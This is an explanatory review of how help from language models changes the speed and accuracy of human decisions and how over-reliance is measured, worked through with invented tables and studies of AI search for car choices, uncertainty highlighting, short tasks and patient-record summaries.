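# How Help from Language Models Changes the Speed and Accuracy of Decisions, and How Over-reliance Is Measured

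## How speed, accuracy and over-reliance are measured

Language models such as ChatGPT are computer programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and write summaries in ordinary language. People now consult them to choose a car, check a news claim or diagnose a patient. In most of these settings the person makes the final decision, so its quality depends on how often the model is right and how the person uses its answer.

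Researchers study decisions made with a model's help by giving people tasks with known answers, showing them the model's advice, and recording how long they take and how often they are right. The main danger they look for is over-reliance, which means accepting model output that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have improved the decision. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people can rely on advice without trusting its source, as when a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

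Automation bias is the older name for relying too heavily on a machine. Researchers described it among pilots using automated cockpit aids and later among clinicians using diagnostic and prescribing software. Its two forms are acting on a wrong prompt and missing a problem because the software raised no alarm.

### Three ways to run the experiment

In the simplest experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups. The share of correct decisions in the group without the model is the unaided accuracy, and the difference in decision time between the groups is the time saved or lost. Decision time runs from seeing the task to submitting the final answer, so it includes writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its answer. Starting the clock only when the model's answer appears would leave out the prompting and waiting, and so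 understate how long people take with the model.

When separate groups work with and without the model's help, researchers can't tell how a particular person who had help would have answered alone. If that person submits the same wrong answer as the model, the advice may have persuaded them, or they may have held that view already.

In the answer-first design, each person answers alone, then sees the model's advice, then may revise. Researchers took the procedure from earlier work on how people use advice from other humans, and most studies in the field now use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments. Twenty used an answer-first procedure and four showed the advice together with the task, with some using both. Nearly all the participants were lay people, mostly online crowdworkers.

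Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance is measured more accurately when people answer before seeing the advice or when they see it at once. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer first, partly because they think crowdworkers who see advice alongside the question have little reason to engage with it, which can artificially raise over-reliance. They also concede that making people answer first forces them to think. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the advice at once because many real decisions include no independent human judgement beforehand, and because people may anchor on their first answer. An answer-first study therefore probably underestimates over-reliance among users who go straight to the model.

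The answer-first design also cannot show that advice saves time. The person has already spent the full unaided time before the advice appears, and considering the advice can only add to it.

In an experiment with optional consultation, people choose on each task whether to ask the model. The consultation rate is the share of tasks on which they ask, and using the model on some tasks but not others is called selective reliance. This design is the closest to ordinary use, but it complicates every measure below because the researcher sees how people respond to advice only on the tasks where they chose to ask for it.

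### One set of decisions, four over-reliance figures

The following invented numbers illustrate the measures. Someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in an answer-first experiment, and the model's advice is right on 75 and wrong on 25. The error share (the proportion of tasks on which the model's output is wrong) is therefore 25%.

| First answer | Model's advice | Final answer | Number of decisions |
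|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

(Two more combinations are possible, in which a person agrees with the model at first and then submits the opposite answer. They are rare enough to set at zero here.)

The first answers were right in 45 + 9 + 6 = 60 cases, so unaided accuracy is 60%. The final answers were right in 45 + 21 + 9 = 75 cases, so assisted accuracy is 75%.

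The follow rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's advice. Here it is 82%. The person gave the model's answer in 66 of the 75 cases where the model was right (88%) and in 16 of the 25 where it was wrong (64%). The difference between these two rates, 24 percentage points, is the person's discernment. Someone who followed right and wrong advice equally often would have a discernment of zero, whatever their overall follow rate.

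Follow rates don't separate persuasion from prior agreement, and in 55 of the 100 cases the person's first answer already matched the model's. The switch fraction uses only the 45 cases where the two first disagreed. The person switched to the model's answer in 27 of these, so the switch fraction is 60%.

Schemmer and colleagues split the switch fraction by whether the person's first answer or the model's answer was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched when they were first wrong and the model was right. In the table, that is 21 out of 30 cases, or 70%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept their answer when they were first right and the model was wrong, which is 9 out of 15 cases, or 60%. Schemmer and colleagues regard 100% on both measures as a theoretical ideal, because some of a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn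 to spot.

Now for over-reliance itself. All of the following figures describe the same person making the same 100 decisions.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 16 / 25 | 64% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, out of all cases where the person was first right and the model wrong | 6 / 15 | 40% |
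| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, out of all initial disagreements | 6 / 45 | 13% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, out of all decisions | 6 / 100 | 6% |

The 64% follows what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The 40% is 100% minus RSR. It fits the stricter definition that von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) adopt from Schemmer and colleagues in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which requires that the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person changed their mind. The 13% comes from the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. It needs particular care because its denominator includes the 30 disagreements in which the model was right and over-reliance was impossible. A person who always gave in to wrong advice would score only 15 out of 45, or 33%.

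Much of the gap between 64% and 40% comes from the ten decisions in the bottom row of the first table, where the person and the model made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. They argue that when all the answers agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves, and that it matters ethically whether the advice misled someone who would otherwise have been right. That is a good reason to report RSR but a weaker one for dropping the ten cases altogether, because a model that confirms a mistake may stop the person from looking again, and RSR doesn't measure that harm.

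The rate of under-reliance also depends on the denominator. The person rejected right advice nine times, which is 12% of all right advice, 30% of the cases where that advice would have corrected them (100% minus RAIR), or 20% of all disagreements.

### Following more and judging better

A high RSR is not enough to show good judgement, because someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues comes close to this pattern. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier (an older kind of AI than a language model). In the group that saw advice without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But participants switched from right answers to wrong advice about 28%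 of the time, almost as often as they switched from wrong answers to right advice. They hardly distinguished good advice from bad, and mostly kept their first answers. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before advice to 53.9% after it.

Participants in a study by Bo and colleagues switched to a model's advice about twice as often as the people judging hotel reviews, and were only somewhat better at choosing when to switch. They answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. With no warning or other intervention, those who disagreed with the model switched to its advice 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong.

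This is why studies should report discernment separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation. It formally separates two sources of loss, which are following the recommendation too often or too seldom and failing to discern when to follow it. The benchmark is a perfectly rational decision-maker who faces the same task with the same information.

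A score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice will rise if people simply follow advice more often, as long as enough of it is right, even if their judgement doesn't improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised such a score, called appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

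### The error share at which help stops paying

Assisted accuracy depends on three numbers. Write e for the error share, r for people's accuracy when the model is right, and w for their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = (1 − e) × r + e × w

In the invented table, r is 66/75 (88%) and w is 9/25 (36%). With e at 25%, assisted accuracy is 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 36% = 75%, as before.

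Help stops paying, as far as accuracy goes, when this sum falls to the unaided accuracy, u. Setting (1 − e) × r + e × w equal to u and solving for e gives the break-even error share:

e* = (r − u) / (r − w)

For the table, the break-even error rate is (88 − 60) / (88 − 36) = 28/52, so these people gain from the model as long as it errs on fewer than about 54% of tasks. If a more skilled group scores 80% alone and has the same r and w, its break-even point is 8/52, or about 15%. A model that errs on a quarter of tasks therefore helps the first group but makes the more skilled group less accurate.

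The formula is useful because experimenters often fix the error share themselves, to get enough model errors to study how people respond to them. Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice equally often on the LSAT questions. Schemmer and colleagues had a classifier with 86% accuracy but picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The assisted accuracy in such studies therefore doesn't predict what people would achieve with the same system at work. A reader who knows r and w can put a more realistic e into the formula.

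This calculation relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that r and w stay the same when e changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on unreliable automation, so w would probably fall as the model improves. The second is that people working alone do equally well on the tasks the model gets right and the tasks it gets wrong. The invented table was built this way, with 60% accuracy in both cases. If a model instead fails mostly on questions that people also find hard, its errors reduce accuracy less than the formula implies, and the true break-even error share is higher.

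A stricter test than whether a person decides better with the model than alone is whether the final decisions are better than the model's own, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity. The person in the table did not achieve this. They got nine decisions right by rejecting wrong advice and nine wrong by rejecting right advice. Their checking took time and left their accuracy at 75%, the same as if they had accepted all the advice.

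### Speed against accuracy

Help from a model involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy when people decide faster but make more mistakes, or take longer but make fewer. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the relative importance of saving time and avoiding mistakes, which no experiment can settle in general. There is no trade-off when people become both faster and more accurate, or both slower and less accurate, for instance because they read a long answer and then believe its mistakes.

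Measuring only correct decisions per hour can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose people working alone take 60 seconds per decision and get 60% right, which gives 36 right and 24 wrong decisions an hour. With a model, they take 40 seconds and get 50% right, which gives 45 right and 45 wrong. Correct decisions per hour have risen by 25%, but the number of mistakes has nearly doubled.

People can also decide faster but less accurately without a model, just by hurrying. So when people using a model are faster and less accurate, the model may have had no effect beyond that of hurrying. To find out, a study has to compare them with unaided people who have equally little time.

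Extra time can improve one measure of accuracy without clearly improving another. In one condition, Bo and colleagues had the model argue for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the recommendation themselves. On the LSAT questions, RSR rose from 44% to 63%, and participants spent significantly longer on the advice relative to their time on the first answer. But their share of correct final answers did not differ significantly from that of participants who got the plain recommendation.

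### Why a conversation is harder to score

The discussion so far assumes a yes-or-no recommendation and a known right answer. Dropping either assumption complicates measurement. With five options, for example, a person and a model can both be wrong and still disagree. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance. The definition used by Schemmer and colleagues excludes it because the person's first answer was already wrong.

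When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice, so the measured rate of reliance depends on how much movement counts. Bo and colleagues also asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, and measured how far each person moved from their first estimate towards the model's. People relied on the model in 79.7% of trials if any movement counts as reliance, 60.7% if they must move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they must adopt the model's number almost exactly.

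Over-reliance is harder to measure when a system gives its advice in prose. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers have measured over-reliance and why their methods fit language models badly. In one of its examples, someone is choosing between option A and option B. An older system would recommend one of them. A language model may argue for both, or it may recommend A with reasons that the user finds convincing, after which the user picks B. In the second case, it is unclear whether the user relied on the model. A single answer can also be correct in one sentence and wrong in the next, and people may accept some parts and reject others.

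RAIR and RSR depend on a clear "before" and "after", which a conversation over several turns removes. A user asks, reads, rephrases and asks again, and an early suggestion can shape the later questions. By the end, there may be no independent first answer to compare with the final one. Unsurprisingly, the few experiments on language models that Ibrahim and colleagues found used only true-or-false judgements of factual statements.

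Their proposed replacements include measuring how much of the model's text survives in the user's final draft, tracking what people adopt from turn to turn, planting known errors, and recording whether people click through to sources. Planting errors looks the most promising for measuring over-reliance, because it again gives researchers a known wrong answer to check for. The amount of surviving text shows how much a person copied, but not whether they should have.

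For tasks with no agreed answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging outcomes, so that over-reliance would mean relying on the model and failing to reach the goal. This has the same problem as the ten shared mistakes in the table, because a person who relies on the model and fails might have failed without it too. Their definition of under-reliance accounts for this by requiring that the person could have succeeded only by relying on the model, but their definition of over-reliance makes no such comparison.

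Some researchers instead ask people how willing they are to rely on a system. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conversational assistant based on a language model with a graphical dashboard that has no AI, for industrial decisions. Because the dashboard gives no AI recommendations to accept or refuse, the study measures intended reliance, which is how willing participants say they are to rely on the system for later tasks. This allows both tools to be compared on the same scale, but it doesn't show how often anyone accepted a wrong answer.

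## Choosing a car with an AI search tool

Comparing two cars' measurements is a useful test of speed against accuracy because the buyer can look the measurements up and one answer is right. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 American crowdworkers to imagine running an urban delivery service that needed vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two SUVs. The better one had the higher ratio of cargo space to length, because it would hold more parcels and be easier to park. Cargo space meant all the room behind the driver's seat with the other seats folded down.

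The researchers randomly assigned each person either an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links, or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced OpenAI model available to outside programmers. The AI tool answered in sentences and gave no sources. It kept no memory of earlier questions, and the researchers set it up so that the same wording always produced the same answer. Each person had to make between one and ten queries per task and received $4 regardless of how well they chose.

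RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from this experiment because nobody answered before using a tool. The "unaided" group could search the web, so its accuracy reflects web search without a language model rather than memory alone.

### Half the time, with one bad result

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
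| Complexity of each query (out of 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on the four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the hard task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool cut decision time by about half, starting with the first task. People made slightly fewer queries with it, but their queries were more complex. The complexity score counts the elements in a query, which could include two vehicles, two measurements and the calculation of the ratio. People with the search engine often typed little more than the name of one car. They still needed fewer than four queries on average to find four measurements, because the search engine often led them to pages that compared the two cars.

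On the first four tasks, which compared popular models, the groups did about equally well. The three-point difference in favour of the AI tool could easily be due to chance. The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong. On that task, people using the AI tool were half as accurate as those using the search engine.

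Hurrying alone is a poor explanation for that gap, because people with the AI tool saved time on the easy tasks without losing accuracy.

The 93% accuracy for the search engine comes from a small group. The AI group had 51 people, and the published percentages and standard errors are consistent with a search group of 29, of whom 27 chose correctly. The two groups total 80 people, but the researchers recruited 90. If the missing ten gave up on the search engine because it was slower, the people left in that group would be the more patient ones, and 93% would slightly overstate how accurately people choose with a search engine.

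### How the error arose, and who escaped it

An SUV has two figures for cargo space, a smaller one with the rear seats up and a larger one with them folded down. The task called for the larger figure. When people asked the AI tool to make the whole comparison, it tended to use the smaller figure for the 4Runner, which made the 4Runner seem to have less cargo space than the other car when it actually has more.

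Whether people encountered this error depended on how they worded their queries and how many they made. Of the 30 who made a single query on the hard task, 23 received the wrong answer, and most of those 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions. The other seven, who mostly put the question in their own words, received the right answer. Four of the ten people who made two queries received a wrong answer, but none of the 11 who made four or more did.

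Those 11 people avoided the error only because they never saw it. Comparing two cars on two measurements takes four queries at one number per query, and the tool answered all of their queries accurately. This is probably because the model has only one thing to get right when someone asks about one car's cargo space. To answer the pasted question, it has to pick the correct version of each figure, divide, and compare in one answer.

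Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same car or measurement again. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), adds that the wrong cargo figure was abnormally small, but that this didn't prompt anyone to make another query.

Participants chose for themselves whether to split the question. Those who did may have been more careful or better at arithmetic, so their perfect score doesn't show how the others would have done if told to ask for one number at a time. However, the tool always gave the same answer to the same wording, so anyone who typed those queries would have seen the same correct numbers. Some people might still have combined the numbers incorrectly, and it's unclear how much of the saved time the extra queries would have taken.

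On the hard task, all 51 people in the AI group followed the tool's advice. It was right for 24 of them, who chose correctly, and wrong for the other 27, who chose wrongly. The follow rate was 100% for both right and wrong advice, so discernment was zero. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accepted, was 100%.

That is an extreme result, but participants had little basis for judging the tool's answer. It gave no sources, and repeating the question would have produced the same mistake. The tool had also just handled four easy comparisons, and Spatharioti and colleagues note that putting the hard task last made over-reliance more likely. Participants seem not to have noticed anything wrong. They rated their results about as reliable as the search group rated theirs, and they enjoyed the experience far more.

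People rarely asked for a whole comparison at once when they searched for cars. In Bing's 2022 records for the 25 best-selling SUVs, fewer than one query in 200 named two vehicles. The experiment gave participants a ready-made question to paste, and queries to the AI tool grew more complex as the tasks went on. The older habit of looking up one fact at a time would probably have protected participants from mistakes.

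### What each extra error buys

These results can go into the break-even formula from the previous section. Taking 95.3% as accuracy when the tool is right, 47% as accuracy when it is wrong and 92.3% as accuracy without it gives

(95.3 − 92.3) / (95.3 − 47) = 3.0 / 48.3, or about 6%.

On these figures, the AI tool lowers accuracy once more than about 6% of tasks are ones where it gives wrong answers as often as it did for the 4Runner. The 47% accuracy is an average over people who received a wrong answer and people who received a right one. If the error share counts only wrong answers that people received, accuracy when the tool is wrong is 0%, and the break-even share drops to 3.0 / 95.3, or about 3%.

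Both figures are imprecise because they depend on the three-point difference on the easy tasks. If that difference was due to chance and the two tools are equally good on easy tasks, any error at all makes the AI tool less accurate. If the true accuracy with the search engine was 83%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the 6% rises to about 25%.

Beyond the break-even point, people who use the AI tool save time but make more mistakes. The tool saved 1.8 minutes per decision, or 180 minutes per 100 decisions. The table shows how many extra mistakes they make per 100 decisions as hard tasks become more common, calculated from each group's accuracy on easy and hard tasks.

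| Share of tasks like the 4Runner | Correct with AI tool | Correct with search engine | Extra errors per 100 decisions | Minutes saved per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 3 fewer | No extra errors |
| 10% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 1.9 | 95 |
| 20% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 6.8 | 26 |
| 50% | 71.2% | 92.7% | 21.5 | 8 |

The 20% row matches the experiment, in which one task in five was hard. At that error share, 100 decisions take about 180 minutes less and produce about seven fewer correct answers, so people save about 26 minutes for each extra error. That is too little time to justify buying the wrong delivery vehicle, but it might be acceptable to someone deciding which of two cars to read about next.

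The calculation assumes that one question about one car is typical of everything the tool gets wrong, and that the three-point advantage on easy tasks is real. Without that advantage, the saving would be about 20 minutes per extra error. Like the 6% figure, the 20% figure refers to tasks that tend to produce errors. If people received wrong answers on 20% of all tasks and always followed them, they would lose about 16 correct answers per 100 decisions and save only 11 minutes for each one lost.

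The times are averages on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very slow decisions, so the total time saved was probably more than 180 minutes.

Finally, the table assumes that people behave the same way however often the tool is wrong, which isn't always true. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people worked on diagrams with an AI tool whose error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%. Those who saw more errors used the tool less. But people can adjust only to errors they notice, and the car buyers seem to have noticed none.

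### Colouring the low-confidence numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visual warning would make people check the model's answers. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. The researchers coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. They had to use GPT-3, an older model, because these probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5.

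All 120 participants used this AI tool for three car comparisons, two easy ones followed by a hard one. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence numbers in red, and a third saw low-confidence numbers in red and high-confidence numbers in green. Accuracy on the hard task was 26% with plain text, 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green. All the groups did well on the easy tasks.

Accuracy rose because the colours prompted people to ask follow-up questions, mainly when there was an error to find. Among those who began the hard task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours made a meaningful follow-up query, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. On the easy task just before it, the figures were 5 of 24 and 2 of 19.

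On the hard task, people checked more when they saw colours, making an average of 3.0 queries with red alone and 3.6 with red and green, compared with 2.2 with plain text. Both groups with colours also took significantly longer to decide. Red and green together slowed people slightly on the easy tasks too, where accuracy was already high. Red alone caused no detectable delay on the easy tasks and raised accuracy on the hard task almost as much. Red alone therefore seems the better choice, although groups of about 40 people are too small to be sure.

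The experiment tested highlighting under close to ideal conditions. The researchers designed the hard task so that the model's mistakes would tend to have low probabilities, and red therefore usually marked the wrong number. A model can still assign a high probability to a mistake, which this scheme would colour green. The researchers also gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first on the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. Even so, more than four in ten of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

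Highlighting did less well in a later test with a newer model. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. When the researchers shaded individual words according to the model's uncertainty, people agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without shading. Neither accuracy (64.8% with shading, 65.7% without) nor time differed significantly. The shading also did not significantly change how much more often people agreed with right answers than with wrong ones.

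Differences between the two experiments could explain the results. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the numbers that decided the question, and made sure the wrong one stood out. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded words throughout the answer and did not select answers for how well the shading matched the mistakes. They note that models are often overconfident when wrong. Readers may then take an unshaded mistake as confirmed.

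Villavicencio and colleagues also tried showing a separate uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning. People who saw these scores clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty information, and they were no more accurate. So people can treat a warning meant to encourage checking as a substitute for it. Later experiments on factual claims test showing people evidence instead of a verdict.

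### AI search after 2023

Both car experiments used tools from 2023 that could not search the web. Newer AI search tools use much more capable models, retrieve web pages, and usually link to them. The confusion over the 4Runner's seats is therefore weak evidence about how often current tools make mistakes.

More recently, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results, for the *New York Times*. It used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The newspaper reported that the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

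An error rate of 9% is above both the 3% and the 6% break-even estimates from the car experiment. But those estimates depend on how well people do with ordinary search and how often they accept a wrong answer, and both could differ for other questions and tools. The test questions may also be harder or easier than what people usually ask. Google objected that the analysis has "serious holes", The Decoder reported. The same analysis found that the summaries became more accurate after the upgrade, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%.

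Links help only people who open them. In browsing data from 2025, *Investigating Click Behaviors* (2026) found that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The overviews may not have caused this difference, because they may appear mostly for questions that need no further reading. Users very rarely clicked on the sources that the overviews cited.

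People describe themselves as more careful. In a representative survey of 1,503 Americans, many reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Both findings could be true if people check only answers that matter to them or look suspicious, and the wrong cargo figure apparently did not look suspicious enough.

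In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people each researched one yes-or-no health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Of those who saw only ordinary search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw a deliberately wrong AI summary above the results. The summary also reduced the share of people who opened any result from 85.2% to 64.2%.

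Some people in that experiment reached the right answer despite a wrong AI answer, which nobody did on the 4Runner task. Having other sources in view probably helped, but an accuracy of 43.2% is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Across the whole experiment, people who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. People chose whether to open results, just as they chose whether to split the car question, so the difference may partly reflect who they were.

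AI search may not save time when people choose things other than cars. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 people chose a live event in New York from a catalogue of about 4,000, with a chance of winning tickets to it. Those who could search only by chatting with an AI tool took 3.57 minutes on average, while those with ordinary menus and a search box took 2.75 minutes. Typing requests and waiting for replies took up 37% of a chat session, compared with 3% of a session with menus. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

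The difference makes sense because the AI tool could spare car buyers four look-ups and a calculation, whereas a menu of events already takes only a few clicks. Allu and Kagan found that people looking for something specific did about as well with chat alone as with menus. Among people with no particular event in mind, those using chat alone valued their chosen event at about $16 less than those using menus. Spatharioti and colleagues had expected the opposite, that AI search would help even more when people explore without a fixed question.

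## Short tasks and document summaries: how much time is saved

AI search halved the time people took to compare two cars, but many requests to a language model replace much less work. Asking a model for a synonym, or for instructions for boiling an egg, may take as long as managing without it. A model should save more time when it summarizes a long document, but the reader may have to check the summary against the source.

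### Expected and actual savings on 24 short tasks

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the time people expect to save on short tasks with the time they actually save. They wrote 24 tasks that people can finish in under five minutes, covering four kinds of work: finding information, processing it, explaining or carrying out a procedure, and writing. Some tasks were easy, such as naming one Olympic medallist, and others were hard, such as naming ten.

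In the experiment, 836 American adults did the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page, while a hidden timer ran. Another sample of 401 people only read the tasks and predicted how long they would need to do them alone and with help. Some imagined help from AI, and others from a highly intelligent fellow participant. Yu and colleagues kept the two samples largely separate because people who had already thought about a task might have done it faster.

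People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average, compared with 17 seconds for the human helper, but those who worked with GPT-4o took about as long as those who worked alone. Predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average, while tasks done with GPT-4o took 58 seconds longer than predicted. The actual saving therefore works out to about 8 seconds, which is too small to distinguish from none.

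The predictions for working alone look more accurate than they were because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Processing information took 29 seconds longer than people predicted, and writing took 24 seconds less. With AI, however, the work took longer than predicted in all four categories, on both easy and hard tasks.

GPT-4o saved about 26 seconds on hard tasks, but no time on easy ones. People were significantly faster with it on only three of the 24 tasks: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text.

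Help from GPT-4o did make the work feel easier. After each task, people rated how demanding, rushed and stressful it had been, among other things. Their average effort score was 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale with GPT-4o, and the drop was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and one result is slight evidence against it. If easy sessions with AI taught people to expect fast ones, frequent users should make larger errors. But how often people used AI did not predict the size of their error, so experience doesn't seem to correct the mistake either.

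Programmers had made a similar mistake in an earlier trial by the research organisation METR. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, and their estimates of the time saved were about 40 percentage points too high. That result is now out of date because coding tools have improved a great deal. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are also consistent with no effect.

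METR considers the follow-up unreliable because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the real saving is probably larger. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people spending some of their time with AI on things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. Counting the time such a task would have taken by hand exaggerates the saving, since nobody would have spent that time. METR also warns that all of these self-reports may be too high.

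### Prompting, waiting and reading

To see where the time went, Yu and colleagues split each assisted task into three parts:

time with AI = time writing prompts + time waiting for the model + time reading and using its answer

Waiting for the model took 2.9 seconds on average, so a faster model would have saved almost no time. Overall, people split the rest of the time roughly equally between prompting and reading, but on tasks that involved processing information, prompting took 33 seconds longer than dealing with the answer.

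The split probably understates reading time slightly. Prompting time ran until the person's last prompt, so if they asked a follow-up question, the time they spent reading the earlier answer counted as prompting. More than 70% of the conversations had only one prompt and one answer, so most were unaffected.

People could have shortened the prompting by pasting in the instructions, and 18.5% of prompts were direct copies. Copying lowered the effort score slightly but didn't significantly reduce the total time. Other people did much of the work before prompting the model. One participant read the article, which was most of the work, then described it in a sentence because it was too long to paste, and had the model expand on that description.

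Reading the AI's answer added the most time on a logic problem. Participants saw an argument about the weather: if it is raining and sunny, there is a rainbow; there is no rainbow; so either it is not raining or it is not sunny. They had to construct a similar argument about a pot, a stove and some water. They expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used GPT-4o took 111 seconds longer than those who worked alone.

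Most of the delay on this problem came after the answer appeared, with people spending 114 seconds longer on the model's answer than on writing their prompts. GPT-4o tended to reply at length, replacing the statements with the letters P, Q and R and naming the rule of inference. One participant called this "a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms. People using GPT-4o had to understand its explanation as well as the original argument.

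Someone who pasted the model's answer without reading it would have finished sooner but risked a mistake. This experiment can't measure that trade-off, because Yu and colleagues removed answers that were wrong, careless or off the point. The times above therefore exclude any case where someone quickly accepted a wrong answer from the model. The removed answers made up only 6.3% of those from people working alone and 4.0% of those from people using GPT-4o, so including them would probably change the average times little.

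Yu and colleagues also decided who would use GPT-4o. People who can choose might skip it for easy tasks and still save time on hard ones. However, the people who made predictions expected AI to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, which suggests that users would choose badly.

### Summaries of patient records

A hospital patient's record can contain hundreds or thousands of notes, so a summary could save a doctor far more reading than any of those 24 tasks required. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight physicians and the records of eight patients with heart failure. For each patient, the physicians answered 19 questions on topics such as past heart procedures, test results and medication. They always had the full record, and for every other patient they also had a summary written by GPT-4o.

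GPT-4o first extracted specified facts, such as measurements of how well the heart pumps, from recent notes, and then combined them into a short summary. References at the end gave the type and date of each source note so that physicians could check statements against the record.

Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 minutes without one. The saving of 51 seconds, or 8%, was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether summaries save time. If its roughly 60 record reviews are treated as independent, the published figures are consistent with anything from nearly three minutes saved to one minute lost. Practice made a bigger difference than the summaries, with physicians averaging 12.50 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last.

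The time saved also varied widely between physicians, more than chance would easily explain. Some saved a good deal of time with a summary and others did not. Some physicians found that the summary's layout didn't match how they think, or could navigate the record well enough to prefer using it directly. A few noticed mistakes or gaps in the summaries and trusted them less afterwards.

Physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone and opened the record for the rest. They relied on the summary alone for 83% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of questions about whether the patient had a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that confirming something is in a summary is easier than trusting that something missing from it is also missing from the record. A physician who checks the record to rule something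 out has to read both, which uses up some of the time saved.

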